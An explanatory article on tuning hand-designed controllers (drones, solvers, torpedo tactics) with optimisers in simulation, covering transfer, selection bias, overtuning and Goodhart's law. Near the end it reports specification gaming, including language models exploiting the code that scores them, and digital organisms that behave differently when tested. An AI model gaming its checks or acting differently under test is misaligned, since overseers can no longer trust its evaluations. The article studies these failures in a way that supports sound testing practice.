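# Tuning hand-designed systems with machine learning in simulation, and whether the gains transfer to untested conditions

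## What is tuned, against what, and how transfer is checked

A hand-designed rule that steers a missile, holds a drone on its course or paces the data a computer sends contains constants, called *design parameters*. They set how strongly to correct an error, how long to wait, or when to switch from one behaviour to another. Finding good values by hand takes experience and many trials, so engineers commonly use an optimisation program, which runs the system repeatedly through simulated situations and keeps the values that score best. The structure of the rule does not change. *DiffTune* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2022) dates the first commercial products for tuning controllers automatically to the 1980s. Machine learning methods now tune dozens of parameters at once and can score a whole mission, such as a lap of a race track.

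A tuned design has to work in situations other than those it was tuned on. *Transfer* is how much of a measured gain remains in those new situations. It can affect both money and safety, because a customer or regulator may accept a product based on an *acceptance test* agreed in advance. A design can pass that test and succeed in every simulated situation, yet still fail in weather, traffic or combat that nobody specified. Small drones are useful for studying this because researchers can tune the same controller separately on several flight paths, then fly each tuned version on the other paths.

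### The tuning loop

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Many times a second, its flight controller compares the drone's position with the planned one and commands a thrust and a turning moment to close the difference. One common design, the geometric tracking controller, has roughly this form:

$$F = -k_p e_p - k_v e_v + F_{\text{path}}, \qquad M = -k_R e_R - k_\Omega e_\Omega + M_{\text{path}}$$

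The four $e$ terms are the errors in position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. $F_{\text{path}}$ and $M_{\text{path}}$ are the force and moment that an ideal drone would need to fly the path without error. The $k$ terms, or *gains*, set how strongly the drone corrects each error. Each gain has a separate value for each axis, which makes twelve design parameters to tune.

1. The optimiser proposes a candidate $\theta$, a vector with one value for each gain.
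2. A simulator flies the drone with those gains through every situation in the *scenario set*, here a list of flight paths. At each time step $k$ the controller computes a command $u_k = h(x_k, \bar{x}_k, \theta)$ from the actual state $x_k$ and the desired state $\bar{x}_k$, and the simulator computes what follows, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$.
3. A formula turns each flight into a score. Cheng and colleagues give as an example the squared tracking error plus a penalty on control effort, $L(\theta) = \sum_k \lVert x_k - \bar{x}_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert u_k \rVert^2$, where a lower value is better.
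4. The optimiser combines the scores over the scenario set, uses the total to choose the next candidate, and repeats until the budget runs out. The engineer keeps the candidate with the best total.

Optimisers differ in how they choose the next candidate. Random search draws candidates at random within set limits and keeps the best, sometimes making small random changes to them. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards the low scorers and makes new ones by altering and mixing the rest. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters, then tries values where the model predicts a good score or is very uncertain. This reduces the number of trials, which helps when each takes a lot of time or computation, though Cheng and colleagues call it inefficient above about twenty parameters. Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward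 to improve a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and an action can be a set of gains. If the equations for the drone and controller have derivatives, a program can also calculate how the score changes with each gain and adjust the gains to improve it, as DiffTune does.

All of these optimisers rely on the scores to determine what counts as good, so flight paths left out of step 2 and physical effects left out of the simulator have no influence on the result.

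### Gains for one speed, flown at another

For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced the simulator in step 2 with a real 0.63 kg quadrotor. They still used a mathematical model to work out which way to move each gain, but every score came from a measured flight. They tuned the gains on a circle of one metre radius three times, at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, with up to ten flights each time. They stopped the 2 m/s run after seven flights, when the drone began to oscillate. After tuning, they tested each set of gains on the same circle at all three speeds and on two kinds of figure eight not used in tuning. The table gives tracking errors in centimetres for the tuned gains, for gains set by hand and, where reported, for the starting gains. A star marks a flight with minor pitch oscillation.

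| Flight path | Tuned at 1 m/s | Tuned at 2 m/s | Tuned at 3 m/s | Hand-tuned | Before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 1 m/s | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5* | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Circle, 2 m/s | 27.2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| Circle, 3 m/s | 72.8 | 31.7 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 61.8 |
| 3D figure eight, slower | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.8* | 5.3 | – |
| 3D figure eight, faster | 10.6 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 9.2 | – |
| Vertical figure eight, slower | 12.5 | 10.5 | 9.7* | 9.6 | – |
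| Vertical figure eight, faster | 17.8 | 13.0 | 9.8 | 12.7 | – |

Tuning at 1 m/s reduced the error on the circle by 3.2 cm. At 2 m/s, the same gains reduced it by only 0.3 cm compared with the starting values, and at 3 m/s they increased it by 11 cm. Only the speed changed between these tests; the vehicle, the controller and the size of the circle stayed the same. These gains also did worse than the hand-tuned ones on six of the seven paths. The scores came from real flights, so bad scoring in simulation cannot explain these results.

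Cheng and colleagues liken the result to a neural network that has overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely to do well on others. They attribute this to the controller's structure. The controller corrects errors in fixed proportion, and in their view no single set of gains can work well in all conditions, because the fast circle needs a different combination from the slow one. This explanation is physically plausible. Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, note that the geometric controller does not explicitly account for rotor drag, motor lag or motor limits, and that engineers usually set the gains to compensate for these effects. Drag and motor demand grow with speed, so gains that compensate well at one speed should compensate badly at another.

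The table supports a milder claim than "no set suits all", though. The gains tuned at 3 m/s have the lowest error on five of the seven paths, come within a millimetre of the lowest on a sixth, and beat the hand-tuned gains on six. Their drawbacks are the oscillation on the three slow paths and about 6 cm of extra error on the 2 m/s circle. Nobody tuned a set on all three circles together, so how well a deliberate compromise would perform remains unknown. The experiment does show that the choice of tuning path determined whether the gains worked on nearly all the paths or were almost useless.

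Sanghvi and colleagues ran a similar cross-test in simulation, using Bayesian optimisation and four paths of similar shape and rising speed. Controller gains tuned for the slowest path gave an error of 75 cm on the fastest, compared with 28 cm for the fastest path's own gains. Gains tuned for the fastest path gave an error of 8.7 cm on the slowest, about seven times the 1.2 cm achievable there. Transfer worsened with distance from the tuned condition, and gains for the two fastest paths were almost interchangeable. The size of the errors at high speed fits a finding in *AutoTune* (Loquercio, Saviolo and Scaramuzza, 2022) that a controller becomes more sensitive to its parameters as the manoeuvre gets faster.

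Tuning on a broader set of scenarios can make the gains transfer much better. In a separate simulation, Cheng and colleagues tuned four parameters of a simple car model on nine paths at once, with speeds up to 1 m/s, and then tested them on four new path shapes, three of them at up to 2 m/s. The average loss on the tuning paths was 0.36. On three of the new shapes it was between 0.07 and 0.39, but on the fourth, a twisting path, it rose to 2.05. The untuned parameters scored between 21 and 975 on the same four shapes, but those were arbitrary starting values, so beating them is weak evidence of transfer. The loss on the tuning paths is a better benchmark, and by that measure the gain mostly held.

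### From a simulator to somewhere else

Romero, Govil and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning*, tuned a drone-racing controller that constantly plans a short stretch ahead and trades speed along the track against distance from a reference line. The parameters are four general weights plus two numbers for each gate, which set how strongly the drone must stick to the line near the gate and how far around the gate this applies. That makes 18 parameters on one track and 30 on another. In each round the optimiser drew sixteen sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, tested each over two simulated laps, and moved the distribution towards the sets with high scores. The score rewarded short laps and heavily punished missed gates. After thirty rounds in a simple simulator, tuning continued for another thirty in a slower one with detailed aerodynamics.

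The result carried over to real flight. On the 18-parameter track, the tuned controller averaged 5.27 seconds a lap in the detailed simulator, and its fastest real lap took 5.29 seconds. The best real lap with parameters that an expert had tuned by hand for several weeks was 5.8 seconds. The advantage over hand-tuning was larger in real flight (about half a second) than in the detailed simulator (0.15 seconds). This comparison is limited because the hand-tuned lap comes from an earlier publication and a fastest lap doesn't measure how often the drone crashed. In the detailed simulator, 90 per cent of the tuned candidates completed the course.

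On the 30-parameter track, the hand-tuned controller finished a lap in 9.17 seconds in the simple simulator but hit something in the detailed one. The automatically tuned controller finished in both simulators and in the real world. The experiment is good evidence for the value of the detailed simulator, but it provides almost no evidence about other tracks, because Romero and colleagues flew the controller on the same tracks they had tuned it for. A new track needs a new tuning run, if only because the number of parameters depends on the number of gates.

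A controller can change its gains in flight if no fixed set suits every speed. In *MetaTune*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the hand-designed control law and trained a small neural network to set its twelve gains twenty times a second, along with six parameters for the part of the system that estimates disturbances such as wind. They trained the network in one simulator and tested it, without further adjustment, in another with more realistic aerodynamics and motors. They compared it with fixed gains that they had optimised with the same gradient method.

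At 2 m/s the adaptive gains did worse than the fixed gains in eight of nine combinations of path and wind, by up to 15 per cent. At 3 and 4 m/s they did better in all eighteen combinations, including two in which the drone with fixed gains crashed. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fixed gains already suited the gentle conditions, so constant adjustment only added disturbance. They claim in the abstract that adaptation reduced error by up to 40 per cent under strong disturbance, but the largest reduction in their results table is about 24 per cent. The average is about 13 per cent over the sixteen fast cases in which both versions finished. Adaptation let the drone survive a wider range of conditions but made it slightly less accurate where a fixed setting was already good. The study includes no real flights.

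The year before, Sanghvi and colleagues had used a related method, in which a network predicts how well the drone will track the next second of its path with a given set of gains, and a random search picks the best set twice a second. On a family of curves absent from the training data, the method had an average error of 0.11 m, against 0.17 m for gains set by hand. Without information about the upcoming path, the error was 0.19 m and the advantage disappeared. On a real drone, the method cut the average error by 5 cm compared with hand-tuning, mostly in height, although the real drone was noticeably less agile than the simulated one.

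### Three ways to lose a gain

The drone results separate causes of failure that a single failed flight could not distinguish. One is a scenario set that is too small or too narrow, which lets the optimiser improve the score by relying on features that other conditions do not share. This is called *overfitting to the scenarios*. It happened with the gains tuned at 1 m/s, because the set did not include a 3 m/s circle, although one was easy to describe and fly.

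Another is a *wrong simulator*. The *reality gap* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does, and *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides its sources into four. The simulator may compute motion wrongly, or it may misrepresent what the sensors report. Training may not cover the situations the robot meets, which is the same problem as the narrow scenario set. Or the score may credit a success that would not count in reality, as when a simulated part reaches the right depth in a socket but would not hold in a real fixture. This last error is close to specification gaming and Goodhart's law, where a design meets a target as written but misses its purpose.

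Simulator errors are more dangerous when an optimiser tunes the design than when it is made by hand. A policy can come to depend on solid bodies slipping through each other, or on false jolts from rounding errors, because these raise the score. As a safeguard that takes little computation, the Shanghai team recommend replaying a sample of the successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or slightly altered contact forces, and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

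The remaining cause is *unspecified conditions*, situations that neither the scenario set nor the contract describes. Examples are an unforeseen kind of gust and an opponent who changes tactics after studying the product. Engineers can fix a narrow scenario set by adding conditions they know about, such as a flight speed of 3 m/s, but they can't add conditions nobody has thought of. Adding scenarios doesn't fix a wrong simulator either, because an error in the drag, for example, is present in every scenario. The first step there is to send the same commands to the simulated and the real machine and compare the responses, which shows whether the simulated motion is at fault.

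### What each check can show

Engineers have five common ways to check a tuned design. The table lists them roughly from the weakest evidence of transfer to the strongest.

| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tuning scenarios again | A search that failed, or a score that varies from run to run | All three ways of losing a gain |
| Held-out scenarios of the same kind | Overfitting to the particular examples | Other kinds of scenario; simulator error |
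| Scenarios outside the tuned range | A scenario set that was too narrow | Simulator error; conditions the tester did not think of |
| A different simulator | Dependence on errors in the first simulator | Errors that both simulators share |
| The real system | Simulator error, in the conditions flown | Conditions not flown |

Repeating the tuning scenarios gives weak evidence because the winner was chosen for its score on them, and that score tends to be too high (*selection bias*). The Shanghai team's rule for physical trials is that "trials used to select a policy cannot certify it." Repeats do show roughly how noisy the results are. For the gains tuned on the 3 m/s circle, Cheng and colleagues report an error on that same circle of 17.7 cm in the last tuning flight and 15.4 cm in the later comparison, so differences of a centimetre or two in their results deserve little weight.

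*Held-out scenarios*, which the engineer keeps out of the tuning and uses only to measure the finished design, remove that bias. However, they don't show how the design performs outside the family of scenarios they come from. The gains tuned at 1 m/s would have scored very well on a hundred new circles at 1 m/s, but testing outside the tuned range revealed their failure. Sanghvi and colleagues also tested outside the tuned range, using unfamiliar curves, and this gave them their best evidence that a method had learned something general.

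A second simulator is most informative when it rests on different assumptions from the first. In the racing study, the hand-tuned drone finished the longer track in one simulator but not in the other, which gave warning of a possible failure without the loss of a drone. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may omit the same effect.

The real system comes last in the table because it contains every physical effect, modelled or not. The order is only rough, because a real flight over the tuning path can fail to reveal that the gains were tuned on too narrow a set of scenarios. PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, has a built-in routine that tunes entirely on the real machine. According to PX4's documentation, the routine takes about 40 seconds and pilots should run it in calm weather. This avoids simulator error, but the tuning flight doesn't measure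 how the new gains behave in a strong wind. That takes a flight in strong wind. Of the drone studies here, only the one by Cheng and colleagues included systematic real flights across speeds and paths that the gains had not been tuned for.

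## Why a tuned design scores better on its own tests than elsewhere

A tuned design usually scores better during tuning than afterwards, even if the simulator is perfect and the conditions stay the same. The optimiser keeps the candidate with the best score, which may reflect a good design, luck on the tuning scenarios, or both. The luck doesn't carry over to new scenarios, so the tuning score usually overestimates the design's performance, an error called selection bias.

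### The best of a thousand equal designs

Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 designs that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent. The engineer scores every design on 100 scenarios and runs each scenario once. A score is then the average of 100 results, each of which is 0 or 1. Its standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

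About two thirds of the designs score between 45 and 55 per cent, but the engineer keeps only the top one. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard errors above the middle, so the best design appears to succeed about $0.5 + 3.24 \times 0.05 \approx 66$ per cent of the time. On new scenarios it falls back to 50 per cent, because the 16-point gain was all luck. Trying more candidates increases the bias slowly. The best of ten equal designs would appear to score about 58 per cent, and the best of a million about 74 per cent.

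An obvious response is to run each scenario many times. Repetition does help when results vary from run to run, for example because of random gusts or sensor noise, but it leaves another source of luck in place, which is the choice of scenarios. Suppose each design has its own strong and weak scenarios, so that its success rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the average of 0.5, independently of the other designs. With $N$ scenarios run $R$ times each, the variance of a design's score (the square of its standard error) is

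$$\frac{1}{N}\left(0.3^2 + \frac{0.25 - 0.3^2}{R}\right).$$

The $0.3^2$ term comes from the choice of scenarios, and the fraction comes from random variation between runs. Increasing $R$ from 1 to 100 almost eliminates the fraction but leaves the $0.3^2$ unchanged, so the standard error falls only from 0.05 to 0.03. The best design still appears to reach about 60 per cent because it happens to suit these hundred scenarios better than it would suit another hundred.

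| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error | Apparent success of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 | 66% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.030 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 52% |

The second and fourth rows both use 10,000 runs per design, but the bias is about six times smaller when every run uses a new scenario. This agrees with Mauro Birattari's proof that, for a fixed number of runs, an estimate of average performance varies least when each run uses a different problem. *Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (Hutter, Hoos and Stützle, 2007) adopts this result.

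The example exaggerates the bias in one respect, because real candidates resemble one another. An optimiser often makes a new candidate by slightly changing an old one, and both tend to succeed and fail on the same scenarios. An unusually easy set of scenarios raises all their scores together, so no candidate gains much advantage over the others. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the 60 per cent in the second row would fall to about 55.

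Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this resemblance in 66 image-recognition programs. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong about the same picture 85 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 62 per cent if they made mistakes independently. Similar agreement among tuning candidates would cut the winner's excess by a little over a third. Few tuning studies report how alike their candidates were, so an estimate that assumes independent candidates is best read as pessimistic.

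### When some designs really are better

The example also assumes that all the designs are equally good. Suppose instead that the true success rates of the 1,000 designs vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the engineer tests each design once on each of 100 scenarios. The design with the highest score now appears to succeed about 73 per cent of the time, but its true rate is on average about 61 per cent, so only about half of the apparent gain is real.

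Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

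The disappointment falls as the true values move apart, because the best option then depends less on luck to rank first. The original paper overstated this fall because its simulation was faulty. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard error apart. The analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, so choosing correctly doesn't prevent the estimate from being too high.

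Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian statistics, which combine new evidence with what was already plausible. In the simplest version, if the true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each estimate has standard error $s$, then

$$\text{adjusted score} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{score} - m).$$

With $\tau$ and $s$ both equal to 0.05, the fraction is one half and the 73 per cent becomes about 61. If all the designs are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and every score returns to the average. The adjustment gives the engineer a realistic expectation, but it doesn't find a better design. When all the scores are equally uncertain, it moves them all the same proportion of the way to the average, so the same candidate ranks first. It changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance if the optimiser gave weak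 candidates fewer runs.

### A limit on the gap

Probability theory also limits how far the winner's score can exceed its true rate, without any assumption about how the candidates differ. Take one design, fixed in advance, and score it between 0 and 1 on each of $N$ scenarios drawn independently from the same source. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the chance that its average score exceeds its true average by $\varepsilon$ or more at no more than $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $K$ designs, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $K e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

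$$\text{score} - \text{true rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for all $K$ designs at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The limit holds for the winner because it holds for every design.

With 1,000 designs, 100 scenarios and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.22. A winning design that scored 66 per cent could therefore have a true rate as low as 44 per cent. Reducing the limit to 0.05 would take about 2,000 scenarios.

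The limit is lower for small design spaces, because with fewer possible designs, it is less likely that one will score well by luck. An optimiser chooses later candidates after seeing earlier scores, so $K$ must count every design it could have chosen, not only those it tried. A controller with twelve gains and ten possible values for each has a trillion possible designs. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of $K$, the engineer needs only about 310 scenarios to bring it back to 0.22. A neural network with 1,000 adjustable weights, again with ten values each, would need about 23,000. This is one argument for keeping a hand-designed structure and tuning a few numbers inside it. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and a large network may generalise much better than that limit suggests. A small design space also may not contain a good design.

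The worst case is more severe if nobody can count the possible designs. For a search that reacts to earlier scores, Mania and colleagues give a limit on the order of $\sqrt{K/N}$, where $K$ is the number of designs it tries. Overfitting has been milder in practice. Mania and colleagues cite researchers who built new test sets for well-known image-recognition benchmarks and found little or no overfitting after years of repeated use of the original sets.

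The guarantee no longer holds if the conditions change, because the proof assumes that the scenarios in actual use come from the same source as those used for testing. For example, a tight limit for circles flown at 1 m/s would not cover the drone's flights at 3 m/s.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the same bias for controllers trained in a simulator whose physics varies at random. Each simulated world has its own masses, friction coefficients or delays. If $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is the average score of controller $\theta$ on $n$ sampled worlds and $J(\theta)$ is its average over all possible worlds of that kind, the bias is

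$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

They showed that this quantity, which they call simulation optimisation bias, does not grow as the number of sampled worlds increases. Their training program estimates how far the controller has overfitted and stops when the estimate is small enough. Its controllers worked without further training on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart.

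Muratore and colleagues use the same name for a different problem, in which the optimiser exploits errors in the simulated physics. Their derivation covers that problem only if the real machine behaves like one of the worlds the simulator could have sampled.

### Over-tuning in practice

Solvers for hard logic and planning problems contain many constants that affect how fast they find an answer. Hutter and colleagues tuned several such solvers automatically and distinguished two effects. *Over-confidence* means that the winner scores better on the tuning problems than on new ones. *Over-tuning* means that further tuning worsens results on new problems. Over-confidence can occur without over-tuning, since the design with the inflated score may still be the best available.

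Over-confidence can be enormous when results vary widely. Suppose the solver's run time follows an exponential distribution, which Hutter and colleagues say is often close to reality, and the optimiser tries each of $n$ equally good settings once. The shortest time is on average $1/n$ of the true mean, so after 200 trials the winner would look 200 times faster than it is.

To test for over-tuning, Hutter and colleagues tuned SAPS, a solver with four parameters and only 2,401 possible settings, on a single logic problem. They scored each candidate setting on one run, then measured the best setting so far in 1,000 separate runs on the same problem. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the tuning score and the measured performance diverged. In the worst tenth of repetitions, performance declined as tuning went on. Because the problem never changed, both effects came from randomness between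 runs. One run per candidate was too little evidence, even with only 2,401 settings to choose from.

The effect was much smaller when tuning used 100 different problems for each candidate. The same solver, tuned on a family of graph-colouring problems, took 0.040 seconds on the tuning problems and 0.046 seconds on new ones, compared with 5.60 seconds at its default settings. The tuning result understated the time on new problems by about 13 per cent, but the speedup was more than a hundredfold, and nearly all of it carried over to new problems.

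Their remedy was a search called FocusedILS, which compares two candidates on the same problems and gives more runs to those that keep winning. The settings it found took 0.043 seconds on both the tuning problems and new ones. They then took settings that FocusedILS had found on moderately difficult problems and tested them on 500 problems from the entire family, where the average time fell from 263 seconds to 0.43. Hutter and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the problems within the family, and the result gives no reason to expect the same on unrelated problems.

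Extra runs do not stop the results from depending on which problems happen to be in the tuning set. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2009) point out in *ParamILS* that even a very large number of runs on a finite set of problems accurately measures performance on that set only. They recommend large tuning sets that represent the intended use, and they measure the result on held-out problems. With this method they tuned CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program with about 80 parameters that its makers had already set very carefully, and in some cases made it more than ten times faster on new problems.

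Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often over-tuning happens across a large body of published data. Hyperparameters are the settings of a machine learning program, such as the size of a model or the speed at which it learns. An optimiser chooses them by their error on *validation* data that the model did not train on, and a separate test set then gives an independent measure of the error. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the setting with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as

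$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

Overtuning is the current winner's test error minus the lowest test error of any winner so far. *Relative overtuning* is that difference divided by the largest improvement in test error the search had made over its starting point. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value of 1 means it lost all of it.

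The calculation covered tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60 per cent of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10 per cent, the final setting was no better than the starting one. These percentages leave out the 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning never improved the test result by more than 0.001, because those runs had little or no improvement to lose. The rate of overtuning varied greatly between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others.

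Schneider and colleagues examined one of the seven data sets in more detail. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging the validation error over 25 splits of the data instead of using one cut the odds by nearly 40 per cent. The most flexible of the four learning methods had about five times the odds of the simplest. Longer searches raised the odds, but the increase levelled off. Consistent with the arithmetic above, more evidence for each candidate reduces the bias, while more freedom in what the optimiser can fit tends to increase it.

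The validation and test data in these studies come from the same source, so the figures measure only selection bias, not how much performance a design loses in new conditions. Unlike someone with a small data set, an engineer with a simulator can generate more scenarios of the same kind using only computing time.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Selection bias is one case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, weakens its connection to that goal. For a tuned design, the proxy is the score on the scenario set and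 the goal is performance in use.

In *regressional Goodhart*, the mechanism of selection bias, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy value also tends to choose high noise. The thousand equal designs are an example. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest form to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. The two views are compatible because a Bayesian adjustment corrects the expected result, but the engineer can still choose the wrong design because of the noise.

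In *extremal Goodhart*, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. A simulator can fail in the same way if its drag model is accurate only at moderate speeds and the optimiser selects very high speeds because they score best. The drone gains tuned at 1 m/s match this form only loosely. They failed outside the range of the tuning data, but the researchers, rather than the optimiser, took them there by flying a faster circle.

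*Causal Goodhart* arises when an action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the measure of learning but not the learning itself. A tuned controller could do something similar if its design parameters included the smoothing applied to its own position sensor and the score used the smoothed position. Heavier smoothing could then improve the score without making the drone fly any better. The boundary with regressional Goodhart is not sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, treats the causal form as a generalisation of the regressional one. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so the score favours long answers, and selecting for the score produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the two forms should look alike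 in its experiments, and an engineer with only a graph of scores would also struggle to tell them apart.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals. An opponent may study a tuned weapon or game player to find situations it handles badly. A manufacturer may tune a product to a regulator's published test, as happened with the emissions defeat devices in some diesel cars. An optimisation program fits this form poorly because its only goal is the score the engineer gave it. The extremal or causal form better describes cases where the program finds a fault in the simulator, even if the result can look like cheating.

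How much harm these mechanisms do depends partly on the size of the rare, extreme errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* law, where pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a *strong* one, where it harms the goal. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the *tail* of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. This suggests why simulator faults are more worrying than ordinary selection bias. An average over a hundred scenarios, each scored from 0 to 1, is rarely far from the true average. But a fault in the physics code can give a perfect score to a useless or dangerous design, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring design will very likely keep that one if it finds it.

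### Overfitting, specification gaming and test detection

Three different faults can make a design pass its tests and then disappoint in use, though engineers sometimes call them all "overfitting". In *overfitting to the scenarios*, each score is correct, but the scenarios don't represent the conditions of use. In *specification gaming*, the score itself is wrong because the design meets the literal objective in an unintended way. In *test detection*, the design behaves differently when it is being tested, so even a correct score on a realistic scenario is misleading.

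Adding scenarios of the same kind reduces overfitting because it brings the average score closer to the average over all possible scenarios of that kind. It may not help if the score rewards the wrong thing in every scenario, or if the design can distinguish every scenario from real use.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of all three from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. In an example of overfitting, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated creatures that were supposed to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The best creatures ignored most of what they sensed. The program always alternated food and poison, so a creature could get every answer right by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward.

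The score was correct, since the creatures did eat the food and avoid the poison, but they relied on an alternating order that other conditions would not share. Testing them on more sequences with the same alternation would not have exposed this. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order. The remedy for overfitting is therefore to add scenarios that differ in the features a design might exploit, and to check the result on held-out scenarios. The held-out scenarios must also vary in those features, or they will contain the same accidental pattern.

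In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control programs for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The result was a clear case of specification gaming through a simulator. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they stopped the aircraft quickly but smoothly, and lost points for large forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value wrapped round to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have been disastrous.

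Testing more kinds of aircraft might not reveal this, because the same faulty calculation would score them all. The remedy is to correct the score or the simulator and to inspect the best designs directly, especially surprisingly good ones. An independent simulator can also help. A single correction may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues describe how a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed every atom at the same point. After physicists changed their model to forbid this, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

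An acceptance test can have a similar loophole even when no simulator is involved. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used a program called GenProg to repair faulty software, and one of their tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which the test counted as in order. Testing the program on more lists would not have exposed the problem, because it would have returned an empty list and passed each time. The test also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input. Language models that rewrite programs have found comparable weaknesses in the code that scores them.

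Charles Ofria encountered test detection while studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster so he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

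Ofria gave the organisms the same inputs in every test, and some evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test but copied quickly everywhere else. This happened without any intent to deceive, because the test deleted organisms that copied quickly during it, while fast organisms that happened to stop survived.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment, which made them more varied and realistic. This helped because the problem with the fixed inputs had partly been overfitting, but speeds continued to rise. The surviving organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could still speed up later. Any single test whose result decides everything afterwards has this weakness. Ofria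 solved the problem by monitoring copying speed along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

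## Torpedo and air-combat tactics tuned in simulated engagements

The customer judges a torpedo against a contract that specifies the performance it must reach in simulated engagements, which gives an optimiser a clear but narrow target. Larham (2019), in *Future Underwater Weapon Tactical/Homing Algorithm Optimisation Using Machine Learning*, proposed tuning torpedo tactics automatically and warned against designing only for the contract. Ron Larham worked for the defence company BAE Systems, and his short conference paper draws on his experience of tuning by hand.

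### Tuning tactics by hand

In Larham's account, the software that steers a torpedo towards its target consists of separate *tactics*, each for one kind of situation, and a *tactical decision maker* that chooses which tactic to call. The traditional design process has four stages.

1. Engineers adapt the structure from an earlier project, or write an outline with placeholders for the tactics they expect to need.
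2. They write an experimental decision maker that calls a single tactic, run it in a simulator, and adjust the tactic by hand until the results look satisfactory. They then do the same for the other tactics.
3. They adjust the decision maker and the tactics together until the whole system meets the contract's requirements.
4. They test the result in trials and in other simulators, and retune it if they find problems.

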